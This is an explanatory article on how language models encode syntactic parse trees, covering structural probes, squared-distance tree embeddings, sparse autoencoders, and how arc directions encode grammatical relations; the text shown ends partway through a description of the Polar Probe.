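# Syntactic trees in language models: low-rank geometry or sparse features

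## Parse trees, activation vectors and sparse autoencoders

A parse tree is a diagram of how the words of a sentence attach to one another, such as which noun is the subject of which verb and which article goes with which noun. Language models are neural networks that learn to predict text from text alone, without being given parse trees. Researchers can still recover a good part of a sentence's tree by applying just a linear map to the numbers that a model computes while it processes the sentence.

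Other researchers decompose the same activation vectors with a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to express the model's state at each word as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. They hope that each direction will mean something a person can name. It is not obvious how a parse tree would appear in that dictionary, or whether it would appear at all.

### Two trees for one sentence

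A dependency tree links the words of a sentence with arcs, each running from a head to its dependent. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) requires that the tree have one root with no incoming arc, exactly one incoming arc for every other word, and a unique path from the root to each word. In "The dog chased a cat", the root is the verb "chased". "Dog" depends on it as its subject, "cat" depends on it as its object, and each article depends on its noun. Each arc carries a label from a fixed set of relations. Universal Dependencies, a project that publishes parsed sentences in more than a hundred languages, uses 37 relations.

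The depth of a word in this tree is the number of arcs between it and the root.

| Word | Head | Relation | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| The | dog | determiner | 2 |
| dog | chased | subject | 1 |
| chased | none | root | 0 |
| a | cat | determiner | 2 |
| cat | chased | object | 1 |

Tree distance is the number of arcs on the path between two words, whichever way the arcs point. It often differs from distance in the string.

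| Pair | Steps apart in the sentence | Tree distance | Path |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog, chased | 1 | 1 | direct |
| chased, cat | 2 | 1 | direct |
| chased, a | 1 | 2 | through cat |
| dog, cat | 3 | 2 | through chased |
| The, a | 3 | 4 | through dog, chased, cat |

In longer sentences, the disagreement between word order and tree structure matters for meaning. *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, a 2019 post on work by John Hewitt and Christopher Manning, uses the example "The chef who ran to the store was out of food". The sentence contains the string "the store was out of food", but the chef is the one without food. In the parse tree, "chef" is one arc from "was", while "store" is four arcs away.

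The pairs of words at distance 1 are exactly those joined by an arc, so a full table of distances determines the tree except for the direction of its arcs. Depth gives the direction, because the head is always the shallower of the two words. Neither distance nor depth gives the arc's label. "Dog" and "cat" are both at depth 1, one arc from the verb, and only the column of relations in the two tables above shows which animal is chasing the other.

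A constituency tree represents the same sentence as nested phrases. *Linguistic Structure Induction from Language Models* (2024) explains that the words are the leaves and the nodes above them stand for categories such as noun phrase and verb phrase. The example becomes ((The dog) (chased (a cat))), a noun phrase followed by a verb phrase that contains a second noun phrase. Depth now means the number of phrases that enclose a word, counting the whole sentence as one. The depths in sentence order are 2, 2, 2, 3, 3, where the dependency tree gave 2, 1, 0, 2, 1. The verb no longer has the lowest depth, an article is as deep as its noun, and the object is deeper than the subject. Depth can also be a property of the whole tree. *Active Use of Latent Constituency Representation* (2024) defines syntactic depth as the number of edges from the root to the farthest leaf, which is 3 here.

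*Probing for Constituency Structure in Neural Language Models* (2022) compares the word groups in dependency and constituency trees from the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of parsed English. It finds that 97% of the groups in the dependency trees also occur in the constituency trees, but only 54% of those in the constituency trees occur in the dependency trees. In the running example, "chased a cat" is a phrase in the constituency tree but not a group in the dependency tree, where "chased" and the words below it make up the entire sentence.

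Both trees also depend on annotators' conventions. For "The dog was chased by the cat", Universal Dependencies attaches "cat" to "chased" and "by" to "cat", because its designers prefer links between content words. A scheme that made the preposition the head would put "cat" one arc deeper. Jurafsky and Martin write that the most widely used English dependency treebanks were converted from phrase-structure treebanks with automatic head-finding rules. These rules never produce crossing arcs, so they get some sentences wrong, such as "JetBlue canceled our flight this morning which was already late", where "late" should attach to "flight". A probe trained on such trees also learns their errors.

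### Activations and linear probes

A language model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In the running example, each word can count as one token. The model keeps a vector for each token (a list of numbers, a thousand or more in many models) and updates it through a stack of layers, using information from other tokens at each layer. The vector for one token at one layer is called an activation. Activations depend on context, so "dog" has different activations in "The dog chased a cat" and "A cat chased the dog".

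How much context an activation reflects depends on the model. BERT, which many early studies of syntax used, processes the whole sentence at once. GPT-type models pass information only from left to right, so their activation at "dog" cannot depend on a verb that comes later. The subject arc can therefore affect activations only at "chased" or later.

A linear probe is a simple test of whether activations encode some property. The researcher collects activations, labels each one for that property, and fits a weight vector and a constant so that a weighted sum of the activation's entries, plus the constant, predicts the label. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) assembled 113 probing tasks, such as predicting whether a headline ran on the front page. Each probe predicted one label per prompt from the activation at the last token.

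A probe's accuracy can depend on how its labels are defined. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Nanda and colleagues on a small model that had learned to play Othello from records of moves. Probes for whether a square held a black or a white piece reached 62 to 75% accuracy, while probes for whether the piece belonged to the player to move or to the opponent reached 99%. The information was represented linearly, but in a coding the researchers had not tried first.

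A successful probe shows that a property can be read from a model's activations, not that the model uses it. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) stresses this distinction, since even networks with random weights make many properties of their input linearly readable. The structural probe, explained in the next section, also uses a linear map but fits it to tree distances between pairs of words.

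### The linear representation hypothesis

Linear probes work often enough that many researchers have adopted a general picture of activations. The linear representation hypothesis, as Shi and colleagues write it, holds that an activation x is approximately a weighted sum of fixed directions:

x ≈ f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + f₃w₃ + …

Each w is the direction in activation space for one feature, such as "this text is in French", and each f is that feature's value for the current input. The value is zero when the feature is absent.

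Researchers define the linear representation hypothesis differently. Lee and colleagues separate a strong version, in which every feature a network uses is a direction, from a weak version, in which some are. The weak version is hard to refute, but the strong version has apparent counterexamples, since GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B represent the days of the week and the months of the year on circles. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) disputes that reading and shows that such circles can arise when a network compresses correlated one-dimensional features. Park and colleagues, whose formulation Lee and colleagues also review, require not only that a linear probe can measure a concept, but also that all pairs of inputs differing only in that concept share a subspace and that adding a vector can change the concept.

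The sum can have more terms than x has entries. Nelson Elhage and colleagues, in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), found this in small trained networks when the features were sparse, meaning that each was zero on most inputs, and called it superposition. Shi and colleagues work through the smallest case, two features in a single dimension. Let each be 0 or 1, independently, and store only their difference, x = f₁ − f₂. A positive x means only the first feature is on, and a negative x means only the second is. The two features cancel out when both are on, so that case looks the same as both being off. If each is on for one input in a hundred, both are on for about one input in ten thousand, and a decoder that sets negative values to zero recovers about 99% of each feature's variance. The best linear decoder recovers 50%, however rare the features are. Poor performance by a linear probe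 is therefore poor evidence that a feature is absent.

Two directions chosen at random in a space of a thousand dimensions are almost perpendicular, and *Representational Capacity* (2026) points out that the number of nearly perpendicular directions can grow exponentially with the dimension. Because these directions still overlap slightly, a reading along one picks up a little of every other active feature that overlaps it, which is called interference. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) therefore treats linear storage and linear readability as separate assumptions, the second requiring more dimensions than the first. In the theoretical results that Shi and colleagues review, a single linear map that recovers every combination of active features needs a width nearly quadratic in the number active at once, while a decoder that searches for the sparsest explanation can work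 with a width roughly proportional to that number.

### Sparse autoencoders

If activations are sums of this kind, one can try to undo the sum without saying in advance what the features are. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is the usual tool. Hoagy Cunningham and colleagues applied it to language models in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), and Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, give the version that follows, with the symbols simplified here. The encoder turns the activation x into a much longer vector z:

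z = ReLU(E(x − c) + b)

E is a matrix with one row for each unit of the dictionary, b and c are vectors of constants, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The decoder rebuilds the activation:

x̂ = Dz + c

Each column of D is a direction in activation space. The rebuilt vector x̂ is the constant c plus the columns whose units are active, each scaled by its entry in z. One unit, with its activation strength and its decoder direction, is a latent. Shi and colleagues prefer that word to "feature" because a match between the two is what the method is supposed to establish. Training adjusts E, D, b and c to minimise

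‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty on the sum of the entries of z, which makes the network leave most latents at zero. The constant λ sets the strength of the penalty. L0 is the number of latents active on one token, and researchers usually report its average over many tokens.

Penalizing the sum of the entries is a stand-in for penalizing the number of nonzero entries, but it also shrinks active latents towards zero. Gao and colleagues avoid this with a top-k autoencoder, which keeps the k largest values that the encoder produces and sets the rest to zero. The loss is then the reconstruction error alone, and L0 equals k by construction. A later variant, BatchTopK, fixes the average number of active latents per token over a batch, so one token can use more latents than another.

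Typical settings are very sparse. Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, use 16,384 latents and allow 20 to be active per token. Those 20 have to represent everything in the activation, including the word itself, the topic and any information about the tree. The largest autoencoder of Gao and colleagues had 16 million latents and was trained on GPT-4 activations, but when they ran GPT-4 on the reconstructed activations, its predictions were only as good as those of a model with about 10% of GPT-4's training compute.

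Good reconstruction does not show that an autoencoder's latents are meaningful. Gao and colleagues note that an infinitely wide autoencoder with k = 1 could reconstruct every activation perfectly by giving each its own latent, but it would explain nothing. The training objective contains no term for meaning, so researchers check afterwards whether the latents correspond to anything.

### One token at a time

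The loss above contains a single x, and training sums it over tokens, so no term involves two tokens together. Shuffling the activations of a million sentences into random order would not change the sum. *Priors in Time* (Lubana, Rager and colleagues, 2025) points out that this objective amounts to assuming that the latents at each position are independent of the latents at every other. Activations at different positions are not independent, however. In the two models the paper studied, up to 80% of the variance of a token's activation lay in the space spanned by the activations of the previous 500 tokens.

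Some newer designs link token positions. Luo and colleagues let each latent carry part of its value forward to later tokens. The training of Temporal SAEs rewards similar codes on neighbouring tokens, but *Beyond Token Scale* (2026) observes that they still learn to reproduce individual token states. In any case, words that are adjacent in the text may not be adjacent in the tree, as with "chased" and "a".

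A standard SAE can still have access to context, because the activation vector at "chased" may already contain information about "dog" that the encoder can pick up. But the encoder cannot compare that vector with another vector.

A parse tree relates words to one another, whereas a latent is a property of one token's vector, so it is unclear in what sense latents could represent a tree. Depth assigns one number to each word, so it could in principle be the strength of a latent, but distance and arcs belong to pairs of words. If the autoencoder reconstructs both activations of a pair well, it also preserves the difference between them, and so any distance that a linear map computes from that difference, unless the reconstruction error falls in the few directions the map uses. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that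 good reconstruction preserves geometry without necessarily organising it in a readable way, and it counts syntactic relations among the structures that single directions may not capture. The reconstruction could therefore preserve the tree even if no latent corresponded to any part of it.

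## How a linear map recovers tree distance

Tree distance is defined for a pair of words, so Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, applied a linear map to the difference between two words' activations. They hypothesized that a single map, the same for every sentence, would make the squared distance between two words close to the number of arcs between them in the syntax tree. They did not expect distances between raw activations to match the tree this way, because a model has to store much else about each word.

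### The probe and its loss

Let h_i be the activation of word i at some layer, a list of m numbers. The structural probe is a matrix B with k rows and m columns, so B times an activation is a shorter list of k numbers. The probe's prediction for words i and j is

d_B(h_i, h_j)² = ‖B(h_i − h_j)‖²

that is, the sum of the squares of the k entries of B(h_i − h_j). Like tree distance, it is never negative and does not depend on the order of the two words. If two activations differ only along directions that B sends to zero, their predicted distance is zero. B thus selects the part of activation space that counts, the tree subspace, which has at most k dimensions. The number k is the probe's maximum rank.

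Hewitt and Manning left the language model untouched and trained only B, on sentences with known parse trees. Training minimises

Σ over sentences of (1/n²) Σ over pairs (i, j) of | d_T(i, j) − ‖B(h_i − h_j)‖² |

where d_T is the true tree distance and n is the number of words in the sentence. If "dog" and "cat" are two arcs apart and the probe predicts 2.6, the pair adds 0.6 to the inner sum. Dividing by n² stops long sentences from dominating, since the number of pairs grows with the square of the length.

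The loss covers every pair of words. A sentence of 25 words has 300 pairs and only 24 arcs, so most of the training signal comes from pairs with no arc between them. Hewitt and Manning intended this because their hypothesis concerns the distance between every pair of words, which is a stronger claim than saying that the activations show each word's head.

### From distances to a tree

The probe outputs a table of distances between words, and the parse is the minimum spanning tree of that table. A spanning tree links all the words with no loops, and the minimum one has the smallest total length. Kruskal's algorithm finds it by going through the pairs from shortest to longest and keeping each pair unless it would close a loop. The example below applies the algorithm to "The dog chased a cat", with made-up predictions.

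| Pair | Tree distance | Predicted | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| The, dog | 1 | 0.8 | yes |
| a, cat | 1 | 0.9 | yes |
| dog, chased | 1 | 1.3 | yes |
| chased, a | 2 | 1.4 | yes |
| chased, cat | 1 | 1.6 | no |
| The, chased | 2 | 2.2 | no |
| dog, cat | 2 | 2.3 | no |
| dog, a | 3 | 2.9 | no |
| The, cat | 3 | 3.1 | no |
| The, a | 4 | 3.7 | no |

The first four pairs already connect all five words, so the algorithm rejects the rest. It has attached "chased" to "a" instead of "cat". The undirected unlabelled attachment score (UUAS) is the share of true arcs that appear in the predicted tree, ignoring direction and label. Here it is three out of four, or 75%, although the predicted distances are off by only 0.28 on average. Depending on where it falls, a small error can remove a true arc from the predicted tree, while a large error between distant words may leave the tree unchanged.

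Hall Maudslay, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) point out in *A Tale of a Probe and a Parser* that the ranking of the pairs from nearest to farthest is enough to recover the tree without exact distances, because a spanning-tree algorithm only compares lengths. Taking the square root of every prediction would therefore leave the parse unchanged.

### The depth probe

To recover the direction of the arcs, Hewitt and Manning trained a separate matrix, here B′, so that the squared length of a single mapped activation approximates the word's depth:

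‖B′h_i‖² ≈ depth of word i

The loss is again the absolute error, now summed over words and divided by n. The word with the smallest predicted depth is the predicted root.

A good distance probe is not necessarily a good depth probe. Adding the same vector to every word vector in a sentence changes the vectors' lengths but not the distances between them. The distance loss therefore does not depend on where the root is, while the depth loss requires the root to be near zero.

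### Results on ELMo and BERT

Hewitt and Manning tested ELMo and BERT, which were prominent language models in 2019. ELMo is a recurrent network that reads a sentence in both directions, and its layers have 1,024 dimensions. BERT-base has 12 layers of 768 dimensions, and BERT-large has 24 layers of 1,024. The trees came from the Penn Treebank and followed the Stanford Dependencies scheme, which makes a preposition the head of its noun. When a model split a word into several tokens, Hewitt and Manning averaged the tokens' vectors. In the main experiments B was square, so the probe could use the whole activation space.

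The distance correlation in the table is Spearman's rank correlation. Hewitt and Manning computed it for each word, and it is 1 when the predicted and true distances from that word put the other words of the sentence in the same order. They averaged it over sentences of 5 to 50 words. The depth correlation compares the order of words by predicted depth with their order by true depth. UUAS and root accuracy exclude punctuation. The number after a model's name is the layer.

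| Representation | UUAS (%) | Distance correlation | Root found (%) | Depth correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of neighbouring words | 48.9 | 0.58 | 2.9 | 0.27 |
| ELMo 0 (no context) | 26.8 | 0.44 | 54.3 | 0.56 |
| Decaying average of ELMo 0 | 51.7 | 0.61 | 54.3 | 0.56 |
| Untrained recurrent layer on ELMo 0 | 59.8 | 0.73 | 64.4 | 0.75 |
| ELMo 1 | 77.0 | 0.83 | 86.5 | 0.87 |
| BERT-base 7 | 79.8 | 0.85 | 88.0 | 0.87 |
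| BERT-large 15 | 82.5 | 0.86 | 89.4 | 0.88 |
| BERT-large 16 | 81.7 | 0.87 | 90.1 | 0.89 |

The first four rows are baselines. The chain uses no model and links each word to the next, as in the mistaken tree in the example above. It recovers almost half of the arcs because so many English arcs join neighbours. ELMo 0 gives each word a vector built from its spelling, without context or position. The probe does worse on these vectors than the chain does, which shows that it cannot produce trees from word identity alone. It still finds the root in over half the sentences, probably because the form of a word is a good clue to whether it is the main verb.

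The most informative baseline passes ELMo 0 through a recurrent layer that is the same size as ELMo's own but has random weights, so it mixes in context without any training. The trees that the probe recovers from this layer are mostly the chain with simple deviations. The trained layer scores 17 points higher, so most of the tree structure that the probe finds beyond word order probably comes from training on text.

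Hewitt and Manning then limited the rank of B to a maximum of k. In all three models, parsing accuracy stopped improving once k reached 64 or 128, although the activations have 768 or 1,024 dimensions. At k = 64, a probe on BERT-large has 65,536 trainable parameters. They noted that the rank was similar across models but did not explain why.

The result has held up on other architectures. Vigneaux, Kennedy and colleagues (2026), in *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance*, trained rank-64 probes on the Penn Treebank. At each model's best layer, UUAS was 81.5% for BERT-base, 78.3% for GPT-J (6 billion parameters), 77.6% for GPT-2 and 76.2% for ModernBERT. A model pretrained on sentences with shuffled words peaked at 9.3%, far below the chain baseline.

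A linear map recovers tree distance from GPT-2 and GPT-J almost as well as from BERT, although they read only from left to right. In these models, a syntactic arc can affect only the activation at the later of its two words, but that is enough to change the distance between the two words' activations.

Researchers have also applied the method to larger models and other kinds of tree. *H-Probes* (Dawes, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) fitted distance and depth probes to models that were finding paths through small binary trees. *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues, 2025) used Mistral-7B, Llama-2-7B and BERT-large, and found that the probe is biased towards words that are close together in the sentence, so a high score does not by itself measure syntax.

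### What the two scores reward

Hall Maudslay and colleagues questioned whether the probe's loss was suited to finding trees. They kept its distance function and number of parameters but trained it as a parser. Their loss is the total predicted length of the true tree minus that of the minimum spanning tree, so it is zero whenever the true tree is the shortest spanning tree, whatever the other distances are.

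Hall Maudslay and colleagues compared the two losses on the final layer of a multilingual BERT in nine languages. The parser had the higher UUAS in seven of them, including English, where it gained 11.1 points, but the structural probe had the higher distance correlation in all nine. This is because the parser can succeed by placing linked words near each other and all other pairs far apart. A table with 1 for every arc and 5 for every other pair yields a perfect tree, but it does not separate a distance of 2 from a distance of 4. When the researchers recomputed the distances from each method's predicted tree, the difference in correlation almost disappeared.

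Hall Maudslay and colleagues tentatively prefer UUAS, which parsing researchers understand well. The distance correlation matters more for deciding whether activations hold a geometric copy of the whole tree, because it is the only one of the two scores that depends on how far apart unlinked words are. The parser's gain shows that the 2019 loss does not find the best linear map for recovering arcs, so the original probe's UUAS is a lower bound on what a linear map of that size can recover.

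### Why the distance is squared

Hewitt and Manning found that fitting squared distance consistently worked better than fitting plain distance, but did not explain why. Coenen, Reif and colleagues (2019) gave a geometric explanation in *Visualizing and Measuring the Geometry of BERT*. For any tree, points in ordinary space can be placed so that the squared distances between them exactly equal the tree distances, but for most trees this is impossible with plain distances.

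Plain distance can match tree distance exactly in the running example. Ignoring direction, its tree is a chain, The – dog – chased – cat – a, so the five words fit on a line at positions −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2. This fails for "The dog quickly chased a cat", where the verb has three neighbours, each one arc from it and two arcs from the other two. If "dog" and "quickly" are both 1 from "chased" and 2 from each other, "chased" must be the midpoint between them. It must also be the midpoint between "dog" and "cat". That puts "quickly" and "cat" at the same point, although they should be 2 apart. The same contradiction arises in any number of dimensions and for any word with three or more arcs.

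For squared distance, Coenen and colleagues give a construction that works for every tree. They assign each arc a unit vector perpendicular to those of all other arcs. They place the root at zero and every other word at the sum of the arc vectors on its path from the root. In the running example, e₁ is the vector for the arc from "chased" to "dog", e₂ for "dog" to "The", e₃ for "chased" to "cat", and e₄ for "cat" to "a".

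| Word | Position | Coordinates | Squared length |
|---|---|---|---|
| chased | 0 | (0, 0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| dog | e₁ | (1, 0, 0, 0) | 1 |
| The | e₁ + e₂ | (1, 1, 0, 0) | 2 |
| cat | e₃ | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 1 |
| a | e₃ + e₄ | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 2 |

The squared length of each word's position equals the word's depth. For example, a word at depth 2 is the sum of two perpendicular unit vectors, so its squared length is 2. The squared distance between two words also equals the number of arcs between them. "The" minus "a" is e₁ + e₂ − e₃ − e₄, or (1, 1, −1, −1), with squared length 4, and the two articles are four arcs apart. "Dog" minus "cat" is e₁ − e₃, with squared length 2, and "a" minus "cat" is e₄, with squared length 1.

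The general proof follows the same steps. Subtracting the positions of any two words cancels the arcs that their paths from the root share. Each arc on the path between the two words remains exactly once, with a plus or minus sign. If there are m such arcs, the difference is a sum of m perpendicular unit vectors, so by Pythagoras its squared length is m. Coenen and colleagues call a mapping with this property a Pythagorean embedding.

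PAIR, a Google research group, points out in a companion note to the paper that any two Pythagorean embeddings of the same tree can differ only by being moved, rotated or reflected, since all their distances agree. If the squared law held exactly in a model's tree subspace, the vectors between heads and dependents would therefore have to be perpendicular to one another and of length 1. A probe trained only on distances would then, in effect, have found one vector per arc.

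Coenen and colleagues also showed that 2 is the smallest power that works for all trees. For any power p below 2, some tree has no embedding in which distance to the power p equals tree distance. Such an embedding would place all of a word's neighbours at distance 1 from it and at a fixed distance greater than √2 from each other, which is impossible once the word has enough neighbours. At p = 1.5, five are already too many. For powers above 2 an embedding always exists, by a theorem of Schoenberg, but Coenen and colleagues know of no simple description of its shape.

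### How many dimensions a tree needs

A sentence of n words has n − 1 arcs, and each needs its own perpendicular direction, so an exact embedding takes n − 1 dimensions. Sixty-four dimensions are enough for any tree of up to 65 words, which is longer than the sentences over which Hewitt and Manning averaged their correlations. This may be why models of different sizes need about the same rank, since the number of dimensions required depends on sentence length and not on model width. Every sentence can use the same 64 dimensions because the loss only compares words within a sentence.

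The arc vectors need not be exactly perpendicular. Random vectors in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular, so Coenen and colleagues consider a version in which each word's position is its head's position plus a random vector with an expected squared length of 1. Two words m arcs apart then have an average squared distance of m. For Gaussian vectors in d dimensions, the standard deviation of this squared distance is m√(2/d). In the running example, the squared distance between the two articles would be 4 ± 0.18 in 1,024 dimensions and 4 ± 0.71 in 64. The spread in 64 dimensions is large enough to cause mistakes in recovering the tree distance.

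This random version needs only local information, because each word just has to be near its head's position plus its own offset. PAIR describes an iterative procedure that starts from random positions and repeatedly moves each word towards that target. A network with many layers could conceivably do something similar, though neither the paper nor the note shows that BERT does.

### How real activations depart from the ideal

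Coenen and colleagues applied Hewitt and Manning's probe to layer 16 of BERT-large on Penn Treebank sentences and projected the results onto two dimensions. The plots resembled those of the exact construction and the random one, but not those of points placed independently at random.

The fit is approximate, and the errors follow a pattern. An arc should have a squared length of 1, but the averages for different relations ranged from about 1.2, for verb particles and adverbial clauses, to about 2.5, for fixed multiword expressions, passive auxiliaries and loosely attached clauses. Prepositions lay closer than expected to words they relate to, such as "of" to "part", and pairs of nouns often lay too far apart.

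PAIR offers two possible explanations for this. The lengths may reflect something other than syntax, such as how far apart the words are in the sentence, or the model may represent a tree whose arcs have different weights. The construction allows for weights, since giving an arc of weight w a vector of length √w makes the squared distance between two words equal to the total weight of the arcs on the path between them.

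The probe can recover an arc even when it gets the arc's length wrong. Vigneaux and colleagues found that multiword expressions and passive auxiliaries were among the relations the probe recovered best in BERT-base, although they had some of the longest arcs in BERT-large. Adverbial clauses, which had some of the shortest arcs, were among the worst recovered. The spanning tree depends on whether an arc is shorter than its competitors, so it can include a long arc if the competing arcs are longer still.

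Nothing so far determines the direction of an arc vector. *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (2024) repeats a suggestion that the direction encodes the type of relation, such as an adjective modifying a noun. The structural probe cannot test this because its loss uses only lengths.

### Kernel, orthogonal and hyperbolic probes

Later variants changed the form of the map or the geometry of the space. White, Pimentel and colleagues (2021), in *A Non-Linear Structural Probe*, asked whether BERT stores part of the tree in a form that a linear map cannot reach. They replaced the linear distance with one based on a radial-basis-function kernel, which adds no trainable parameters:

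d² = 2 − 2 exp(−‖B(h_i − h_j)‖² / 2σ²)

On the final layer of multilingual BERT, the kernel raised UUAS in all six languages White and colleagues tested, from 58.0 to 62.8 in English and from 48.5 to 57.0 in Tamil. It had the best distance correlation of their probes in only two languages, and in English the correlation fell from 0.738 to 0.721. They explain that the kernel's distance has a ceiling, so training gives more weight to close pairs than to pairs that are already far apart. They also note that the kernel's formula resembles the one BERT uses to compute attention, and conclude that at least part of the syntactic information is encoded non-linearly.

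The formula does not support that conclusion. The kernel distance always increases when ‖B(h_i − h_j)‖ increases, so both distances rank the word pairs in a sentence identically. The spanning tree depends only on this ranking, so a plain linear probe with the B that White and colleagues trained would produce the same trees and the same UUAS. The kernel instead changed the training, which led to a B that recovers arcs better. This fits the result of Hall Maudslay and colleagues, who gained several points in English by changing only the loss.

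*Introducing Orthogonal Constraint in Structural Probes* (Limisiewicz and Mareček, 2020) keeps the linear distance but splits the map into two steps, rotating the activation and then multiplying each coordinate by its own weight. This probe can express everything the original can, because any matrix B factors into a rotation, a scaling of each axis and a second rotation, and the second rotation does not affect distances. The weights show which directions matter, and several tasks can share one rotation, each with its own weights.

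On BERT-large, the constrained probe's distance correlation was 0.842, against 0.843 for the standard probe, so the constraint did not improve accuracy, but it did reduce memorisation. When both probes were trained on randomly generated trees, which activations cannot contain, the constrained probe's correlation on the training data was 0.136 for depth and 0.220 for distance, against 0.206 and 0.242 for the standard probe.

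The weights also gave a finer measure of dimension, because most of them shrank to zero during training, leaving 189 of 1,024 directions for distance and 137 for depth. Many of the 189 contribute little, so the number need not conflict with Hewitt and Manning's 64. With a penalty on the weights, 76 directions gave a distance correlation of 0.835, 21 gave 0.784 and 14 gave 0.746. Depth needs far fewer directions, since a single one reached a correlation of 0.822 with true depth. When Limisiewicz and Mareček trained several tasks on one rotation at layer 16, 48 of the 62 directions selected for depth were also among the 126 selected for distance. This overlap is expected under the arc-vector picture, since the same vectors determine both distance and depth.

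*Probing BERT in Hyperbolic Spaces* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2021) replaces Euclidean space with hyperbolic space, where the volume of a ball grows exponentially with its radius, much as the number of nodes in a full tree grows with its depth. The probe maps each activation linearly to 64 dimensions, then into a hyperbolic ball, and fits squared hyperbolic distance to tree distance. On layer 16 of BERT-large, UUAS rose from 81.7 to 85.9 and distance correlation from 0.87 to 0.90. On BERT-base, UUAS rose by 3.9 points. The score for the chain of neighbouring words fell from 48.9 to 45.7 and that for ELMo 0 fell by a point, so the hyperbolic probe does not simply parse better on any input.

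The advantage was largest at low ranks and for longer sentences, and the hyperbolic probe, like the linear one, stopped improving at around 64 dimensions. The dimension count above partly explains this. A flat space with fewer than n − 1 dimensions cannot hold an exact squared-distance embedding, so a curved space can help most when the rank is low or the sentence is long. This limit does not explain the gain at rank 64, where almost every sentence is short enough to embed exactly.

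Chen and colleagues suggest that BERT's syntactic geometry may not be Euclidean. Their hyperbolic probe can rank word pairs differently from any Euclidean probe, so it provides better evidence for a different geometry than the kernel probe does. But they changed the geometry and the training signal together, and changing the loss alone has shifted UUAS by as much as 11 points, though on a different model and treebank.

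## How direction encodes the type of a grammatical relation

Distance and depth do not include an arc's label, so even error-free probes for both would give "cat", "chases" and "mouse" the same distances and depths in "The cat chases the mouse" as in "The mouse chases the cat".

The direction of the arc vectors could separate the two sentences. An arc's vector is the difference between the head's activation and the dependent's under the probe's map:

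v = B(h_head − h_dep)

The distance loss constrains the angles between arcs only within a sentence, so a subject arc in one sentence could point in any direction relative to a subject arc in another. If a probe trained only on distances yields subject arcs that point the same way across many sentences, that regularity comes from the language model rather than the probe's training.

### Clusters of arcs in multilingual BERT

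*Finding Universal Grammatical Relations in Multilingual BERT* (Chi, Hewitt and Manning, 2020) looked for this kind of regularity in a 110-million-parameter version of BERT that Google trained on text in 104 languages. The researchers fitted distance probes to Universal Dependencies trees in 11 languages. The probes recovered 76.8% of the arcs on average, compared with 47.9% for a baseline that links each word to the next and 52.9% for probes on the same network with random weights in its attention layers. Probes trained on ten of the languages and tested on the eleventh still recovered 70.4% on average, so the tree subspaces of different languages overlap. The overlap was weakest for Chinese, where the transferred probe scored 51.3% and a probe trained on Chinese scored 66.3%.

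Chi and colleagues then limited the probe to 32 dimensions, computed v for every arc, and plotted the results with t-SNE, which places points on a plane so that close neighbours in the original space stay close. The arcs formed clusters that largely matched the relation labels of Universal Dependencies, although the probe was trained without these labels. French and English arcs with the same label clustered together in a subspace fitted only to English.

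The match was not exact, as these cases show.

| Universal Dependencies | Clusters in multilingual BERT |
|---|---|
| One relation for adjectives | Separate clusters for adjectives before and after the noun |
| One relation for determiners | Separate clusters for definite articles, indefinite articles, possessives and demonstratives |
| Direct and indirect objects are distinct | One cluster for both |
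| One relation for nouns in adjuncts, such as "garden" in "plays in the garden" | With subjects near the start of a sentence, otherwise with objects |
| "Who" in a relative clause is a subject, "that" in "I know that she saw me" is a marker | One cluster for both |

Some of these boundaries follow word order. In a companion post, the Stanford AI Lab suggests that the model sorts the nouns attached to a verb by whether they come before or after it. A direction that seems to encode "object" in English may therefore partly encode "noun after its verb".

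Adjectives show more precisely what depends on word order. Chi and colleagues trained a probe on German, where every adjective in the data precedes its noun, and tested it on French, which has both orders. The probe recovered 93% of the French arcs with the adjective first and 90% of those with the noun first. The length of the arc vector thus carried over to the unfamiliar order, even though the vectors for the two orders form separate clusters.

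The clusters depend on what the model has learned. With random attention weights, arcs grouped mainly by individual words, such as "for" in English and "pour" in French, and the languages barely overlapped. Chi and colleagues also replaced the probe with principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the directions along which the data vary most. The major groups remained, but subjects overlapped with objects, and adjectives after the noun split by language. The tree subspace therefore separates grammatical relations more clearly than a subspace of the same size chosen without using syntax.

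This evidence is weaker than a measurement of direction. Chi and colleagues compared clusters with labels by eye, and t-SNE preserves neighbourhoods rather than angles, so a cluster need not correspond to a single direction. When they plotted the same 32-dimensional vectors on the first two principal components, they saw no clear pattern. They also took the arcs from annotated trees, so the method could reveal new groupings of relations but not a different choice of heads.

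### The Polar Probe

*A polar coordinate system represents syntax in large language models* (Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues, 2024) introduced the Polar Probe, whose training objective includes direction as well as distance. The probe is a single matrix B. The distance between two words is used to predict whether an arc connects them, and the direction between them is used to predict the arc's type and head. The distance term of the objective, L_S, is the structural probe's loss.

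The angular term compares arcs with one another, including arcs from different sentences:

L_A = average over pairs of arcs of (cos(v, v′) − s)²

Here s is 1 if the two arcs have the same type and 0 otherwise. The cosine is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular vectors and −1 for opposite ones. Training minimises L_S + λL_A, with λ set to 10.

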